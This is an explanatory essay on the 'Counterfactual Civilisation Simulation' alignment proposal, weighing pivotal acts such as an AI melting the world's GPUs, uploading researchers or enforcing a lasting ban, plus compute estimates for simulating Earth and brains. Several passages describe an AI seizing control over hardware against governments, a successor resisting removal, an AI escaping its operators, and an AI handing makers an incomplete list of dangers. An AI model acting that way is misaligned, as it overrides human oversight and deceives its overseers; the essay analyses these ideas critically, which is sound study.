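# Could a simulated civilisation design a self-improving AI that performs a pivotal act?

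## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Counterfactual civilisation simulation (CCS) is a proposal in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intended. The idea is to put a founding group of people, with laboratories and farms, on a simulated and otherwise empty Earth, and let their descendants work there until they know how to build a safe and very powerful AI. The descendants would then send the design to whoever is running the simulation.

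The fullest statement of the plan is *Counterfactual Civilization Simulation Version −1.0*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long written about AI risk. The post was part of a 2024 application to a research programme and answers an exercise in which the applicant has a computer of unlimited power. A much shorter follow-up, *CCS: Counterfactual Civilization Simulation*, appeared on 2 May 2024 under the pseudonym Morphism, according to the list of posts in LessWrong's reference entry *Outer Alignment*. Morphism almost certainly wrote both, the application first, because whole passages recur almost word for word and the application includes a promise of a better write-up later.

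CCS is not an established research programme, but it rests on four ideas that alignment researchers have worked on for years: using one powerful AI to remove the danger from all the others, defining an AI's goal by what certain people would conclude after long reflection, copying human brains into software, and building programs that rewrite themselves. The plan needs several of these to work at once.

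### Why anyone would want researchers with more time

The proposal is motivated by the risk that somebody will build an artificial general intelligence (AGI) before people learn how to align one. An AGI is an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. An aligned AI pursues what its designers intended, even when it is powerful enough to resist correction. If a capable enough AGI is built before people know how to align it, its makers may have no way to stop or repair it, and many researchers in this tradition think humanity could die as a result.

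Morphism guessed that 2 to 30 years remained. If alignment needs a century of hard thinking, hiring more people would help somewhat, but much of the research has to wait for other research, so no budget could make up the missing time. Morphism's first idea was to simulate clever people who had much more of some resource than we do, and the first resource considered was time.

Alignment researchers commonly divide their problem into outer alignment, which is specifying the right goal, and inner alignment, which is getting the AI to pursue the specified goal. If a cleaning robot earns points whenever its camera sees no dirt, and it learns to cover the camera, outer alignment has failed because the designers rewarded the wrong thing. Inner alignment can fail even when the designers reward exactly the right thing, because the robot may learn to pursue something that merely accompanied it during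 training, such as the sound of the vacuum cleaner.

The 2025 wording of LessWrong's *Outer Alignment* warns that one system can have both failures at once and that even experienced researchers often cannot tell them apart. It also says outer alignment is hard because conveying the full intention behind a request is close to conveying all of human values, and because a goal that looks fine to the people who wrote it can go wrong when a strong optimiser pursues it. In *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, a teaching script that borrows characters from a Japanese animated series, one speaker recalls with irony the time when people thought outer alignment was the only obstacle. The distinction matters for CCS because the simulated researchers must solve both problems in one version of the plan, but only outer alignment in the other.

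Morphism expects the simulated civilisation to send, at the least, "code for a self-improving one-shot AGI that executes a pivotal act". A self-improving AI redesigns itself or builds its successors, so that its abilities grow without further human design. A pivotal act is an action, usually carried out with a powerful AI, that lastingly prevents anyone from building an unaligned AI that destroys humanity. The plan needs such an act because building one aligned AI would not by itself stop another laboratory from building an unaligned one.

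Morphism does not define "one-shot", which can be confused with a related phrase. A one-shot AI is a program that its operators run once and that chooses a single action from a fixed set of observations. People also talk of having "one shot" at alignment, meaning the first critical try, which is the first use of an AI so powerful that nobody could correct a failure afterwards. Running a one-shot AI to pick a chess move is not a critical try. An AI that works for ten years in a company's data centre is not one-shot, but on some ordinary afternoon its operators may give it a task it could use to escape their control, and that would be the first critical try. The AI in the CCS message would be one-shot in the technical sense, and its only run would also be the critical try.

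The terms "one-shot" and "self-improving" also conflict somewhat, because a program that makes one choice and halts has no later version to improve. They are compatible only if the program improves itself before choosing, or if its single action is to launch a successor.

### The exercise and its four assumptions

The exercise came from Johannes Mayer, a mentor in SPAR, a programme that pairs applicants with supervisors for research on AI safety. Mayer asked for a high-level plan that would save the world with very high probability, cautioned against plans with missing steps, and granted four assumptions:

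1. A discrete model, in which time too comes in steps, describes reality perfectly.
2. The applicant can instantly compute anything that finite memory and finite computation suffice to compute.
3. The applicant knows the current state of the world perfectly.
4. The applicant knows the laws of physics perfectly.

The first assumption lets a digital computer hold an exact copy of the world, with no rounding. The third and fourth supply the copy's starting point and its rules. The second lets the applicant run the copy forwards for as long as it takes and read the result at once. The assumptions do not help the applicant decide what to do with the copy, because knowing the position of every particle does not reveal what an aligned AI looks like.

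The wording sets two limits. Perfect knowledge of the world's state is knowledge of particles, with nothing labelled "Earth" or "Nate Soares". The instant computer handles only finite computations, so the plan needs conditions for ending the simulation, which would never return anything if it never stopped.

Morphism added to Mayer's four assumptions a rule that the applicant may not tell anyone in real life about the computer or hint at it with hypothetical questions. Morphism admits that without this rule the honest answer would have been to ask leading alignment researchers what to do, and the exercise would have tested nothing. The plan is in a sense the same answer, since it also consists of asking those researchers, but in a simulation where they have more time.

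### How the plan would run

The applicant first builds a real facility, which Morphism calls the vessel, and gathers in it everyone and everything the new civilisation will need. This is done because it is hard to pick out a person or a farm in a model made of particles. The intended passengers include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two well-known writers on AI risk, and enough other people to sustain a healthy population. The vessel also contains offices, laboratories and farms.

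The vessel has a flag on top, a square grid of chromium and zirconium tiles whose pattern spells out a string of binary digits. Morphism chose metals rare enough that such a pattern would be unlikely to arise naturally, but common enough for someone with an unlimited computer to afford. The digits would encode data peculiar to this planet. All of Wikipedia would do, though Morphism thinks a few bytes would be plenty. The computer searches the model of the universe for the flag, using a score that falls as a region's chemical make-up approaches the flag's, and copies a fixed volume beneath it. The search also has to resist forgeries, because a distant alien civilisation or superintelligence could in principle build the same flag over its own vessel. Morphism lists that defence as still to do.

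Next, the computer runs the physics of the Earth backwards by about two billion years, to when Morphism guesses the air first had enough oxygen, and sets the copied vessel down on the surface. (If a good landing site is hard to find, Morphism suggests a very strong vessel or a gigantic parachute.) Then the simulation runs forwards. It covers only the solar system, a sphere of fixed radius around the Sun, so that nobody from farther away can interfere. Morphism admits not knowing whether cutting off the rest of the galaxy would harm the Sun or the Earth.

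If all goes well, the founders repopulate the planet and build a society that coordinates better than ours and takes the danger of AI seriously from the start. They have no competitors, so they can delay building AGI for as long as they like. They also know that they live in a simulation and how to send a message out of it. Morphism doesn't explain how they know this, and the added constraint complicates it. The applicant may not tell people in real life about the computer, and that includes the people who walk into the real vessel. A sealed letter that only the copies open might solve this problem.

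The civilisation could die out or go mad, and another intelligent species or an unaligned AGI might then write the message. Morphism's safeguard is a check-in signal. If fewer than a set number of photons in a chosen radio band leave the atmosphere over a hundred years, the simulation stops and returns an error message with a few snapshots of the landing site. The threshold has to be higher than the natural radio background from the warm Earth and reflected sunlight. This looks like a sensible test for extinction, because no new intelligent species would evolve within a century. It does much less against the other dangers, because the signal doesn't identify who is transmitting. A society that has gone mad still uses radio, and an AGI that has overthrown its makers can keep the transmitters running without a gap.

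When the civilisation has a good plan, it signals success by building an output vessel with the same structure as the original vessel but with different data, fixed in advance, in its flag. The computer finds that flag, halts the simulation and returns the contents. Morphism thinks an aligned AGI built by the civilisation would probably compose the message, having worked out a great deal about our world from the material in the original vessel. Besides the code for the pivotal act, the output vessel might hold brain scans of the simulated people, so that they could join the world they had helped to save. If aligned AGI proved impossible, Morphism expects a more mundane plan for preventing unaligned AGI and, if that were also impossible, advice on other threats such as engineered diseases, perhaps as instructions for building a civilisation like theirs.

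Under the rules of the exercise, a failed simulation does the applicant no harm, whatever happens to the people in it. The applicant can read the error message, change the passenger list and try again. But once the applicant runs the code that comes back, a mistake would affect the real world, and Morphism describes the code's writers as far cleverer than the person reading it.

### The version without the unlimited computer

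While writing, Morphism noticed that the plan might work without its magic computer if nobody ever ran the simulation. In *CCS: Counterfactual Civilization Simulation* the simulated civilisation becomes a formal goal, which is a goal written as a mathematical expression whose value the AI must estimate and maximise. People would still build the vessel, fill it and mark it with a flag, but after a little while they would destroy the flag, take the vessel apart and go home. CCS is defined as whatever the civilisation founded by copies of those people would eventually have written beside its output flag, read as a utility function, which is a rule that gives every possible world a score.

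The last step is to build a "singleton", a single AI with no rival able to oppose it, that maximises

E[CCS(world)],

the expected score of the world by that rule. The E matters, because the AI could not possibly compute two billion years of physics. It would have to reason about what the civilisation would have written, as a mathematician can hold well-founded beliefs about a sum nobody has worked out, and choose the actions with the highest expected score given those beliefs.

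The two versions share a story but serve different purposes. In the exercise, the simulated researchers design an AI, so they have to solve both halves of alignment, and people in the real world can at least inspect what they receive before they run it. In the real-life version, somebody on the actual Earth must already have built an AI that faithfully pursues any mathematical goal its makers give it. The simulated civilisation contributes only the goal, and people receive no message that they could inspect. This version therefore assumes the design of a self-improving AI and cannot supply one.

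It also loses the perfect knowledge of the world that Mayer's assumptions provided. The definition has to pick out the vessel from everything that a universal computer could generate, rather than search a known universe for the flag. Morphism calls this "the very very hard part" and describes running the solar system backwards as another very hard part.

### What the author claims and leaves undone

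Morphism's to-do list marks which tasks belong only to the real-life version. The tasks common to both versions mostly involve specifying the mathematics for finding the flag, reconstructing the ancient solar system, recognising the check-in signal and reading the output. The list also includes choosing the passengers, hardening the plan against attack, devising safe tests and building the vessel. The application post works out only one of these tasks, the search for the flag, using a simplified physics that ignores quantum mechanics.

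The tasks marked for the real world are far larger. One is the physics simulation itself, or at least an exact specification of it. Another is an inner-aligned AGI that will maximise any function its makers give it, which is half of the alignment problem. Morphism adds that nobody should publish the method for this, because it would be dangerous in the wrong hands. A third is preventing an unaligned AGI from appearing in the meantime. That is also the purpose of a pivotal act, so the real-life version of the plan needs something close to its own result before it can start.

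Morphism made no large claims for the plan. The application post opens by advising readers other than Mayer that they probably have better uses for their time, and in its retrospective Morphism finds it suspicious that the finished plan grew out of the first idea that came to mind. Morphism also asked whether handing every hard problem to the simulated civilisation was cheating, and decided that it was not, given how hard alignment is. That seems a fair defence of the exercise, but the step Mayer cared about most, working out how to align an AGI, still happens inside the simulation, where the reader cannot see it.

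The remaining hope was that CCS "could become a genuine outer-alignment/value-extrapolation solution". In the follow-up, Morphism thought formal goals were an unlikely path to alignment and judged CCS probably worse than QACI, the formal goal that Leake and Persson wrote out as mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*. Morphism argued that CCS nevertheless seemed safer than QACI, though much harder to carry out. Under the heading for details, Morphism promised to add them later.

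### What would have to be true

Neither version is a plan that anyone could begin tomorrow, but between them they show what a workable one would need.

1. A sufficient act. There has to be some action that stops unaligned AGI everywhere and for good, and an AI has to be able to carry it out.
2. Simulated people, or a usable definition of them. The exercise needs running copies of the founders, while the formal goal needs mathematics that picks out those people and nothing else.
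3. A correct and honest answer. The civilisation has to survive, solve the problem and send what it found, with nobody else writing the message in its place.
4. A goal that survives self-improvement. The AI that performs the act may be a distant descendant of the code in the output vessel, and it has to be after the same thing.
5. A bounded task. An AI strong enough to stop every rival project has to do that and then go no further.
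6. A check before the run. The people who receive the design need grounds for trusting it that do not depend on trying it out.
7. A legitimate decision to run it. A pivotal act would bind everybody on Earth, including the great majority who had no part in building the vessel.

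## Choosing an act that would be enough

Morphism leaves the choice of pivotal act to the simulated civilisation, but anyone judging the plan needs some idea of what the civilisation could choose. LessWrong users have argued over candidates since about 2020, and much of the argument is about which actions count as pivotal.

### What counts as pivotal

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote up the term in 2015 on Arbital, a reference site where he was drafting background reading for alignment researchers. *Pivotal act* now defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Until November 2021, the definition covered anything with a large effect a billion years on, good or bad, so an unaligned AI taking over the universe counted as a "pivotal event". A colleague then narrowed the definition, with Yudkowsky's agreement, because people kept asking how hard the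 easiest pivotal act would be. Destroying the world looks much easier than saving it, so under the old definition people could wrongly answer with a destructive act.

Yudkowsky also asked readers not to stretch the term "pivotal act". He expected that people who discovered their project mattered less than they had hoped would start arguing that it was somehow relevant. For example, a researcher with an AI safety grant might write about robotic lorries and unemployment, arguing that unemployment slows growth and slow growth strains relations between countries, which makes an AI arms race harder to prevent.

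He illustrates the difference with a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any person. Red aces are good, black aces are fatal, and cards are dealt until an ace turns up. A card that slows the dealing by 1% makes no important difference. A card that raises the share of red aces from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but still not pivotal. Raising it from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, even though the game continues.

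People stretched the term anyway. Raemon, in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022), complained that they were applying it to anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A commenter added a useful qualification: a delay can be pivotal if it comes with a way of using the time. Somebody with a plan that works provided humanity survives for six more years needs a delay of only six years. Somebody without such a plan needs a delay that can last as long as necessary. (Another commenter gave up on the Arbital entry partway through, annoyed that it presented the vocabulary of perhaps half a dozen people as that of a whole field.)

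A third commenter would drop the concept of a pivotal act. They argued that engineers make a nuclear power station safe mostly by adding layers of protection, each of which stops some failures from spreading, rather than with one heroic intervention. They also challenged readers to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years. A defender of the term replied that AGI would be new in history, so the lack of precedents proves little, and that no smooth process is making the world safe on its own. Like the third commenter, the alignment researcher Andrew Critch prefers a gradual process, and in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* he argues for one spread over many institutions.

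Johannes Mayer, who set the exercise that CCS answers, thinks part of this dispute is verbal. In *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* (2023), he counts any plan that moves humanity out of danger as a pivotal act, even one with many small steps spread over years, because anyone can give a sequence of steps a single name. Eating ten bananas in a minute would also count if it prevented unaligned AGI. This definition answers the complaint about single actions, but it does little for critics who think small improvements add up, because Mayer still requires the whole plan to save humanity with very high probability.

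### Four tests

For a plan like CCS, an act has to meet four conditions.

1. It works against every project. That includes secret ones, government ones and people running open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and copy.
2. It lasts until people know how to build an aligned AI, and they can end it when they do.
3. It leaves people alive and society working.
4. It needs less capability, or less exact alignment, than building an AI that runs the future well.

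Yudkowsky would accept much less than the third condition requires. He has written that he would accept an AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, because he expects everyone to die otherwise. His position is coherent given that forecast, but most of the people the act would affect do not share it and would reasonably want a lower risk.

The fourth condition is the reason for having a pivotal act. If stopping rival projects took an AI that understood everything people value, its makers might as well ask it to run the future. The Arbital entry therefore treats the central question about limited AI as which pivotal act would make an AI much safer to build, if the AI did that and little else. Safety alone is easy to achieve but isn't enough. Google Maps, for example, is safe but can't stop anyone from building an AGI.

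A commenter on *If we solve alignment do we die anyway* thought that people were using "pivotal act" for two very different achievements. One is gaining permanent control of the world. The other, which might be much easier, is preventing any other AGI from gaining control for the foreseeable future. CCS needs only the second, provided that somebody uses the time it gains.

### Disabling AI chips

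The usual example of a pivotal act is melting the world's GPUs, the graphics processors that run most AI systems. Yudkowsky does not recommend this, but uses it as a rough measure, and a mild overestimate, of the power required. He thinks machines that had to find chips all over the Earth without hurting anyone would be needlessly hard to align.

The example has two versions. One commenter under Mayer's post remembered it as an AI that melts all the GPUs and then shuts itself down, and liked it because an AI with one limited task should be easier to build than one that acts indefinitely. Someone else pointed out that people would make more GPUs. In Yudkowsky's version, the machines also prevent anyone from assembling new networks of GPUs until somebody lifts the ban.

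A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the ban. Suppose a fraction *f* of the world's AI computing power survives, the stock of chips grows by a factor *g* each year, and better algorithms multiply what each chip can do by a factor *h* each year. Effective capacity returns to its old level after

t = ln(1/f) / ln(g × h) years.

If 99% of the computing stock disappears, the remainder triples each year and algorithms don't improve, recovery takes ln(100)/ln(3), or about 4.2 years. If algorithms also improve threefold each year, it takes about 2.1 years. Every later milestone that depends on computing power is delayed by the same amount, because the whole growth curve shifts to the right. These growth rates are illustrative, and the table gives recovery times for others.

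| Yearly growth in chips | Algorithms stand still | Algorithms improve 2× a year | Algorithms improve 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 6.6 years | 3.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 3× | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 2.1 years |
| 4× | 3.3 years | 2.2 years | 1.9 years |

Destroying 99.9% instead of 99% adds only about one year, with threefold growth in both chips and algorithms.

Even these figures probably overstate the delay, because the formula assumes that chip production falls by 99% along with the stock. For the stock to triple in a year, factories must make two new chips for every existing one. If the AI destroyed only the chips and the factories kept expanding at the old pace, they would replace the missing chips in about seven and a half months.

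The model's other omissions could lengthen or shorten the delay. Researchers test new algorithms on computers, so losing the computers would slow algorithmic progress too, which means the delays in the last column of the table are too short. Whoever held the surviving 1% might already have enough to build an AGI. Developers could move some of their work to ordinary processors, or design AI chips that the destroying machines fail to recognise. The model also leaves out politics. Governments might respond to the loss with a ban, which would lengthen the delay, or with a crash programme to rebuild.

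Nobody knows how much time would be enough, but one recent proposal gives a sense of scale. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that publishes forecasts about AI, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, or about fourteen years. It proposes slowing research, making laboratories more open and spreading power more widely among companies and countries. If the stock of AI chips tripled each year, a single act of destruction would have to leave only about one chip in 4.8 million to cause the same delay. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, it would have to leave one in 23 trillion, and the world has far fewer AI chips than that.

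So the effect of destroying the hardware once would not last nearly long enough. Repeating the destruction or policing the factories could make it last, but the AI would then have to keep operating while the owners of the chips and their governments tried to stop it. Commenters on LessWrong expected the nearest government to arrest the team and seize the AI as soon as the act began. Yudkowsky accepted that this was a real political problem and admitted that he did not know how to solve it. A more thorough act would also do more damage to ordinary life, since hospitals, banks and supply chains need computers too.

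### Uploading researchers

Another example on Arbital would speed up researchers instead of acting on chips. An AI that cannot model human minds in detail, and so has little ability to manipulate anyone, designs equipment for scanning brains and running them as software. The AI's operators use this equipment to copy fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal human speed, so a century of work would take less than four days.

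This would not save the world by itself, because the researchers might fail. Yudkowsky counts it as pivotal because it changes the contest by giving fifty researchers practically unlimited time to check their work, when they would otherwise work at the same speed as everyone else and have to hurry. By assumption, nobody else has uploads, so they also wouldn't be just one contribution among many.

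CCS takes the same idea much further. Anyone who could run its simulation would already have performed something very close to an act on Arbital's list, and would be using it to find another. That second act would still be necessary, but uploaded researchers might be able to watch AI projects worldwide and intervene early in particular ones. This would do far less damage than destroying chips everywhere.

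A short delay is much more useful to people who think quickly. The 2.1 years from the hardware example would give each upload about 21,000 years of working time. But Cederborg warns in *A pivotal act AI might not buy a lot of time* that removing outside competitors doesn't remove every reason to hurry. In his scenario, a limited AI uploads a group of people whose intelligence a project has already enhanced, and this removes all the competing projects. The latest and cleverest generation then discovers that its values have drifted from those of the earlier ones. The earlier generations may take away its power if they find out, so even without outside pressure it gambles on building an AI with a goal that nobody has properly analysed.

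In Mayer's version, a single uploaded person runs a million times faster, with access to their own mind and the ability to make copies. He says there are fewer than ten people he would feel really confident about uploading, and he worries that a lone upload might go mad from isolation. The upload could either take enough control to prevent disaster or solve alignment directly. Leaving that choice to the upload requires an uncomfortable amount of trust in one person.

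The fourth test is the hardest for uploading to meet. The AI has to be clever enough to invent a technology people have not managed to build, yet limited enough to have no dangerous uses. Arbital also lists a detailed brain scan among its possible catastrophes, because researchers might learn from it how the brain computes and use that knowledge to build an unaligned brain-like AI before anyone has uploaded a person.

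### Institutions, evidence and defence

Mayer allows for pivotal acts in which no AI takes control of anything. A global institution that regulated AI effectively would count. So would an article so clear and so widely read that nobody who understood it could build an unaligned AGI by accident. But he insists that preventing every such AGI takes a great deal of control over the world, whether one body holds that control or millions of readers share it. He thinks people who prefer regulation because it sounds less like taking over the world have overlooked how much power a regulator would need.

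The article example is weaker than it looks because it depends on two assumptions. When a commenter asked about people who would build a dangerous AI deliberately, Mayer replied that he was assuming there were none, and that the article had reached every relevant person, now and in the future. Without those assumptions, the article works only if it persuades enough people to support enforcement. Arbital classes a world government that monitors dangerous technologies as a borderline case.

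An AI might help with the persuasion. One commenter proposed that a partly aligned AI could warn people of its own flaws, push governments into a ban and then switch itself off. Mayer was more interested in a modest variant, in which the AI finds mathematical arguments and experiments that show how alignment fails. A mistake in these findings would matter less than one in a proposed solution to alignment. If half the dangers the AI identified were imaginary, people would only have been too careful, whereas a false assurance that a design is safe could kill everyone.

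That seems to be the best candidate for an act that a fairly weak AI could assist, but Mayer saw problems with it. An AI able to explain the dangers might already be dangerous, and some of its discoveries might help people build stronger systems. It could also give its makers a convincing but incomplete list of dangers, and they would fix everything on it and believe they had finished.

Another approach is to assume that somebody will build an unaligned AI and to make the world able to survive it. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes aligned AI as a protective "wrapper" that might reduce the need for pauses and other difficult forms of global coordination. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* explains that if defenders could reliably defeat every attack, there would be little reason to strike first.

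Defending against every attack is hard because defenders have many weak points and an attacker needs only one of them. If defenders could stop one kind of weapon completely, an unaligned superintelligence would use another. Defence therefore has to work in every field where an attack could be fatal, and keep working as attackers improve. That makes it a continuing activity, much like enforcement, although it interferes less with people who are doing nothing dangerous.

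### Whether a weak AI could do it

Yudkowsky thinks the obstacle to this entire search is that there are no pivotal weak acts. He means an act that an AI too limited to threaten anyone could perform, that people could not do today without the AI, and that would stop every other AGI from destroying the world a year later.

He argues that people with roughly our abilities want to keep building AI and would resist any attempt to stop them, so no plan that we could devise and carry out ourselves is likely to work. The AI therefore has to think of something we could not. An AI able to outthink capable opponents in the real world is dangerous if its goals are wrong, even if its assignment is narrow, because the abilities needed for one difficult task carry over to others. He adds that people have looked for a weak pivotal act and failed to find one.

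The last point is not strong evidence, because the search has involved a small number of people for a few years, some of them unwilling to discuss their ideas in public. A simulated civilisation with thousands of years might do better, which is one of the more attractive features of CCS. But the argument about opposition would still apply, however long the search.

Yudkowsky has described a possible exception. azsantosk's *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* (2022) collects his remarks about an AI that only proves theorems. Such an AI might work by remembering a vast number of shallow patterns and searching very deeply, without much general understanding of the world. If aliens promised to hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, building this kind of prover would be the obvious thing to do. He was sure it would be much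 easier, but not that it could be built safely. We also don't have an actual theorem whose proof would save anyone.

The pseudonymous azsantosk proposed an indirect pivotal act, which is to use the mathematical AI to earn 100 billion dollars or more, spend the money on an international organisation that monitors dangerous AI research, and build support for a worldwide ban. Azsantosk puts the yearly budgets of the American intelligence agencies NSA and CIA at 10 and 15 billion dollars, so 100 billion dollars would pay for both for four years.

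A commenter objected that these were two separate plans, one for getting rich and one for saving the world with the money, and azsantosk agreed. Rich people and governments already have money, but the plan lacks a way to make reluctant states obey, which azsantosk admitted to having thought much less about. Some of the other suggested uses for the AI, such as breaking common forms of encryption, would also make it considerably more dangerous than a theorem prover sounds.

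Another reply disputes the division of AIs into weak and strong. The commenter who compared AI safety to a power station thought Yudkowsky was treating matters of degree as binary. In the commenter's view, he first sorted acts into pivotal and non-pivotal, then sorted AIs by whether they were strong enough to perform a pivotal act, and ended up with every safety method working only on the AIs that don't matter. Real systems might instead be strong in some fields and weak in others, and several of them, together with willing governments, might achieve something that none could achieve alone.

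On the evidence so far, Yudkowsky's claim is persuasive for an AI acting alone against determined resistance. It is less persuasive where governments want to act and mainly lack evidence or ways to monitor each other, because a limited AI could plausibly help with both. But in that case the governments perform the act and the AI assists. In Morphism's plan, the AI performs the act itself, and an AI that can do that will almost certainly be powerful enough to be dangerous.

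### How long the leader would have

Timing matters as well as power, because the first project able to perform a pivotal act has to finish before anyone else builds something fatal. A commenter under Raemon's post estimated that OpenAI was about six months ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky supposed in 2022 that five other groups would be able to destroy the world within two years of the first group. Both are guesses from an earlier stage of the industry, unsupported by measurements.

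The useful lead may also be shorter than the gap between the best AI and its nearest competitor. If saving the world is harder than destroying it, as the revised Arbital entry says, the leader needs a more capable AI to save it than a trailing project needs to become dangerous. A project six months ahead could reach the danger level first, then take another eight months to build an AI able to stop everyone else, by which time a rival would also have reached the danger level. Open-weight models make this worse, since their developers cannot recall the copies.

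In Mayer's exercise, the applicant would use the lead to check the finished code and decide whether to run it. In the real-life version, building an AI that pursues its given goal has to fit into the same few months or years, unless something else has already slowed the competitors.

### Once, or for as long as it takes

A single action could be enough if it gave people the means to solve alignment before the delay ran out, as fast uploads might. It could also be enough if it started something that continued without the AI, such as an institution that governments kept supporting. A single attack on the world's hardware would do neither, and on the figures above it would cause a delay of between a few months and a few years.

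The remaining possibility is continuing enforcement, which is difficult for the AI in the CCS message because it is one-shot and could enforce a ban only by launching a successor. The successor would need to keep its purpose for years while people tried to get rid of it, then let them switch it off once they knew how to build something better.

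## Simulating the people

Somebody has to simulate the civilisation before it can choose a pivotal act. Morphism copies it particle by particle on an unlimited computer, but people without one have worked on copies that need less computation. Neuroscientists try to model brains cell by cell, and social scientists ask language models to answer as a particular person would. The less computation a copy needs, the more of the person it leaves out, and nobody knows how much it can leave out before it stops being any good at alignment research.

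### Every atom

A physics simulation needs no theory of the mind. If the laws and the starting positions are right, the simulated people think for the same reason that we do. The cost is absurd, though. The Earth has about 1.3 × 10^50 atoms. Programs that simulate molecules usually advance by about 10^-15 seconds at a time, because atoms vibrate so quickly that longer steps go wrong. Ten thousand years contain about 3.2 × 10^26 of those steps, so the run takes

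1.3 × 10^50 × 3.2 × 10^26 ≈ 4 × 10^76

updates of single atoms. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a long survey of attempts to model brains, put the speed of the American supercomputer El Capitan at 1.74 × 10^18 operations a second. If each update took one operation, El Capitan would finish in about 7 × 10^50 years. Morphism also wants the Sun in the simulation, which multiplies the number of atoms by about ten million.

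Memory would be just as big a problem. Even if a machine used only one of its own atoms to record each simulated atom, it would need about as many atoms as the Earth has.

The estimate treats atoms as little balls, but real atoms obey quantum mechanics. An exact description of n particles that can each be in two states generally takes 2^n numbers. For 300 particles that is about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chemists have approximations that need far less computation, but they choose each one to suit a particular problem and check it against experiments, and nobody has one they would trust to simulate a planet full of thinking people.

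Leaving out the rocks doesn't reduce the computation enough. Five hundred human bodies contain about 3.5 × 10^30 atoms, and simulating them for a century would take about 10^55 updates, or 2 × 10^29 years on El Capitan. *TweTriS* (Tchipev et al., 2019) simulated twenty trillion atoms of a very simple fluid, fewer atoms than a single human cell contains, for a tiny fraction of a second.

### The ancient Earth

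With Mayer's unlimited computer, none of those computing requirements matter. But the plan still depends on some real science, and Morphism seems to have got two parts of it wrong.

The air two billion years ago probably had too little oxygen for the founders to breathe, although Morphism guessed that it had enough. Oxygen first rose from almost nothing between about 2.4 and 2.3 billion years ago. For most of the following billion and a half years, geologists' estimates run from less than 0.1% of today's level to about 10%. Oxygen may have come much closer to today's level during an episode that ended slightly more than two billion years ago, but geologists disagree about how close. At the top of Everest, a climber gets about a third of the oxygen available at sea level, and few people survive there for long without bottled oxygen. At a tenth, the founders would pass out soon after they went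 outside.

The first good evidence of breathable air comes much later. Wildfires need air with at least roughly 15% oxygen (ours has 21%), and the oldest known charcoal is a little over 400 million years old. Two billion years ago there were also no land plants, so there was no wood or coal and hardly any soil.

This mistake is easy to fix, because the plan doesn't require such an early Earth. Ten million years ago the planet had good air, grassland, coal and no humans. The founders would have to deal with predators and unfamiliar diseases, but they would have modern medicine and a building full of supplies.

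The other mistake is harder to fix. Morphism proposes simulating only the solar system and reaching the ancient Earth by running physics backwards. If the computer cuts the solar system out of the universe before running physics backwards, the simulation will not arrive at the past.

Reversing history exactly means bringing back the light that the Earth gave off, and the light from two billion years ago is now about two billion light-years away. If the boundary lies a hundred times as far from the Sun as the Earth does, light crosses that distance in about fourteen hours. So the computer can reverse roughly the last fourteen hours before it needs light from the Earth that has already crossed the boundary.

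Missing even a little light would spoil the reversal. A broken egg reassembles itself in reverse only if every molecule moves in exactly the right way, and a tiny disturbance soon ruins that arrangement, so the egg stays broken. The same would happen to everything else in the simulation. The clock would run backwards, but the Sun would go on burning hydrogen and sending out light as usual. After two billion years of this, the computer would probably have simulated something like the Earth's distant future, with a brighter Sun and no oceans, and the vessel would land there.

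In the exercise, the applicant could avoid this by reversing the whole universe first and cutting out the solar system afterwards. That works only if the laws of physics can run backwards, which Mayer's assumptions do not guarantee. He grants a discrete model, and some discrete models lose information at every step. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, many patterns turn into the same next pattern, so you can't tell from the present pattern which one came before.

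Morphism worried more about running the cut-off solar system forwards, but that is much safer. The Sun would stay stable without the rest of the galaxy, whose gravity would barely affect the planets over ten thousand years. The program would have to let light escape at the boundary, and the founders would see planets but no stars in the night sky.

In the exercise, the applicant would see that the run had failed and could try again. In the real-life version, nobody would find out, and the AI would maximise whatever people in a world with no air, or no oceans, would have written.

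### How much computing a brain needs

Copying brains instead of atoms brings the cost down to something that people could conceivably pay. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, wrote the first detailed roadmap for doing it. They distinguish a simulation, which reproduces only what a system does, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes. In their notation, a brain in state x(t) that receives input I moves to the state

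x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

and produces the output g(x(t)). A simulation has to give nearly the same outputs for the same inputs. An emulation has to do that with the same f, give or take a relabelling of the states.

Sandberg and Bostrom think people could emulate a brain without understanding it, though they would need a full list of its parts and the rules for how each one changes from moment to moment. This suits CCS, since nobody can write down what makes Nate Soares a good researcher.

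An emulation would not think exactly the thoughts that the original would have had, because even three neurons can behave chaotically, making tiny differences grow. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore ask only that the copy behave within the range expected of the original, given the random noise that affects every brain. That would be good enough for CCS, which needs the copies to do good research but doesn't need them to predict what the originals will do.

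How much computing this takes depends on how much detail matters. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the estimates in the 2008 roadmap ran from 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second for one human brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, narrowed the range by instead estimating how much is enough to perform any mental task a person can. After consulting more than 30 experts, he thought that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough, and that there was a less than 10% chance of needing more than 10^21.

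The method he trusts most starts from the signals between neurons. The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and he thinks each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second. That gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations for each signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second, and he argues that the same range probably covers learning and the firing of the neurons themselves.

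Some people think this is much too low. *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"*, a reply to a blog post by the AI researcher Tim Dettmers, reports his estimate of 10^21, which he called an underestimate. The reply treats the amount of computation needed as an open question.

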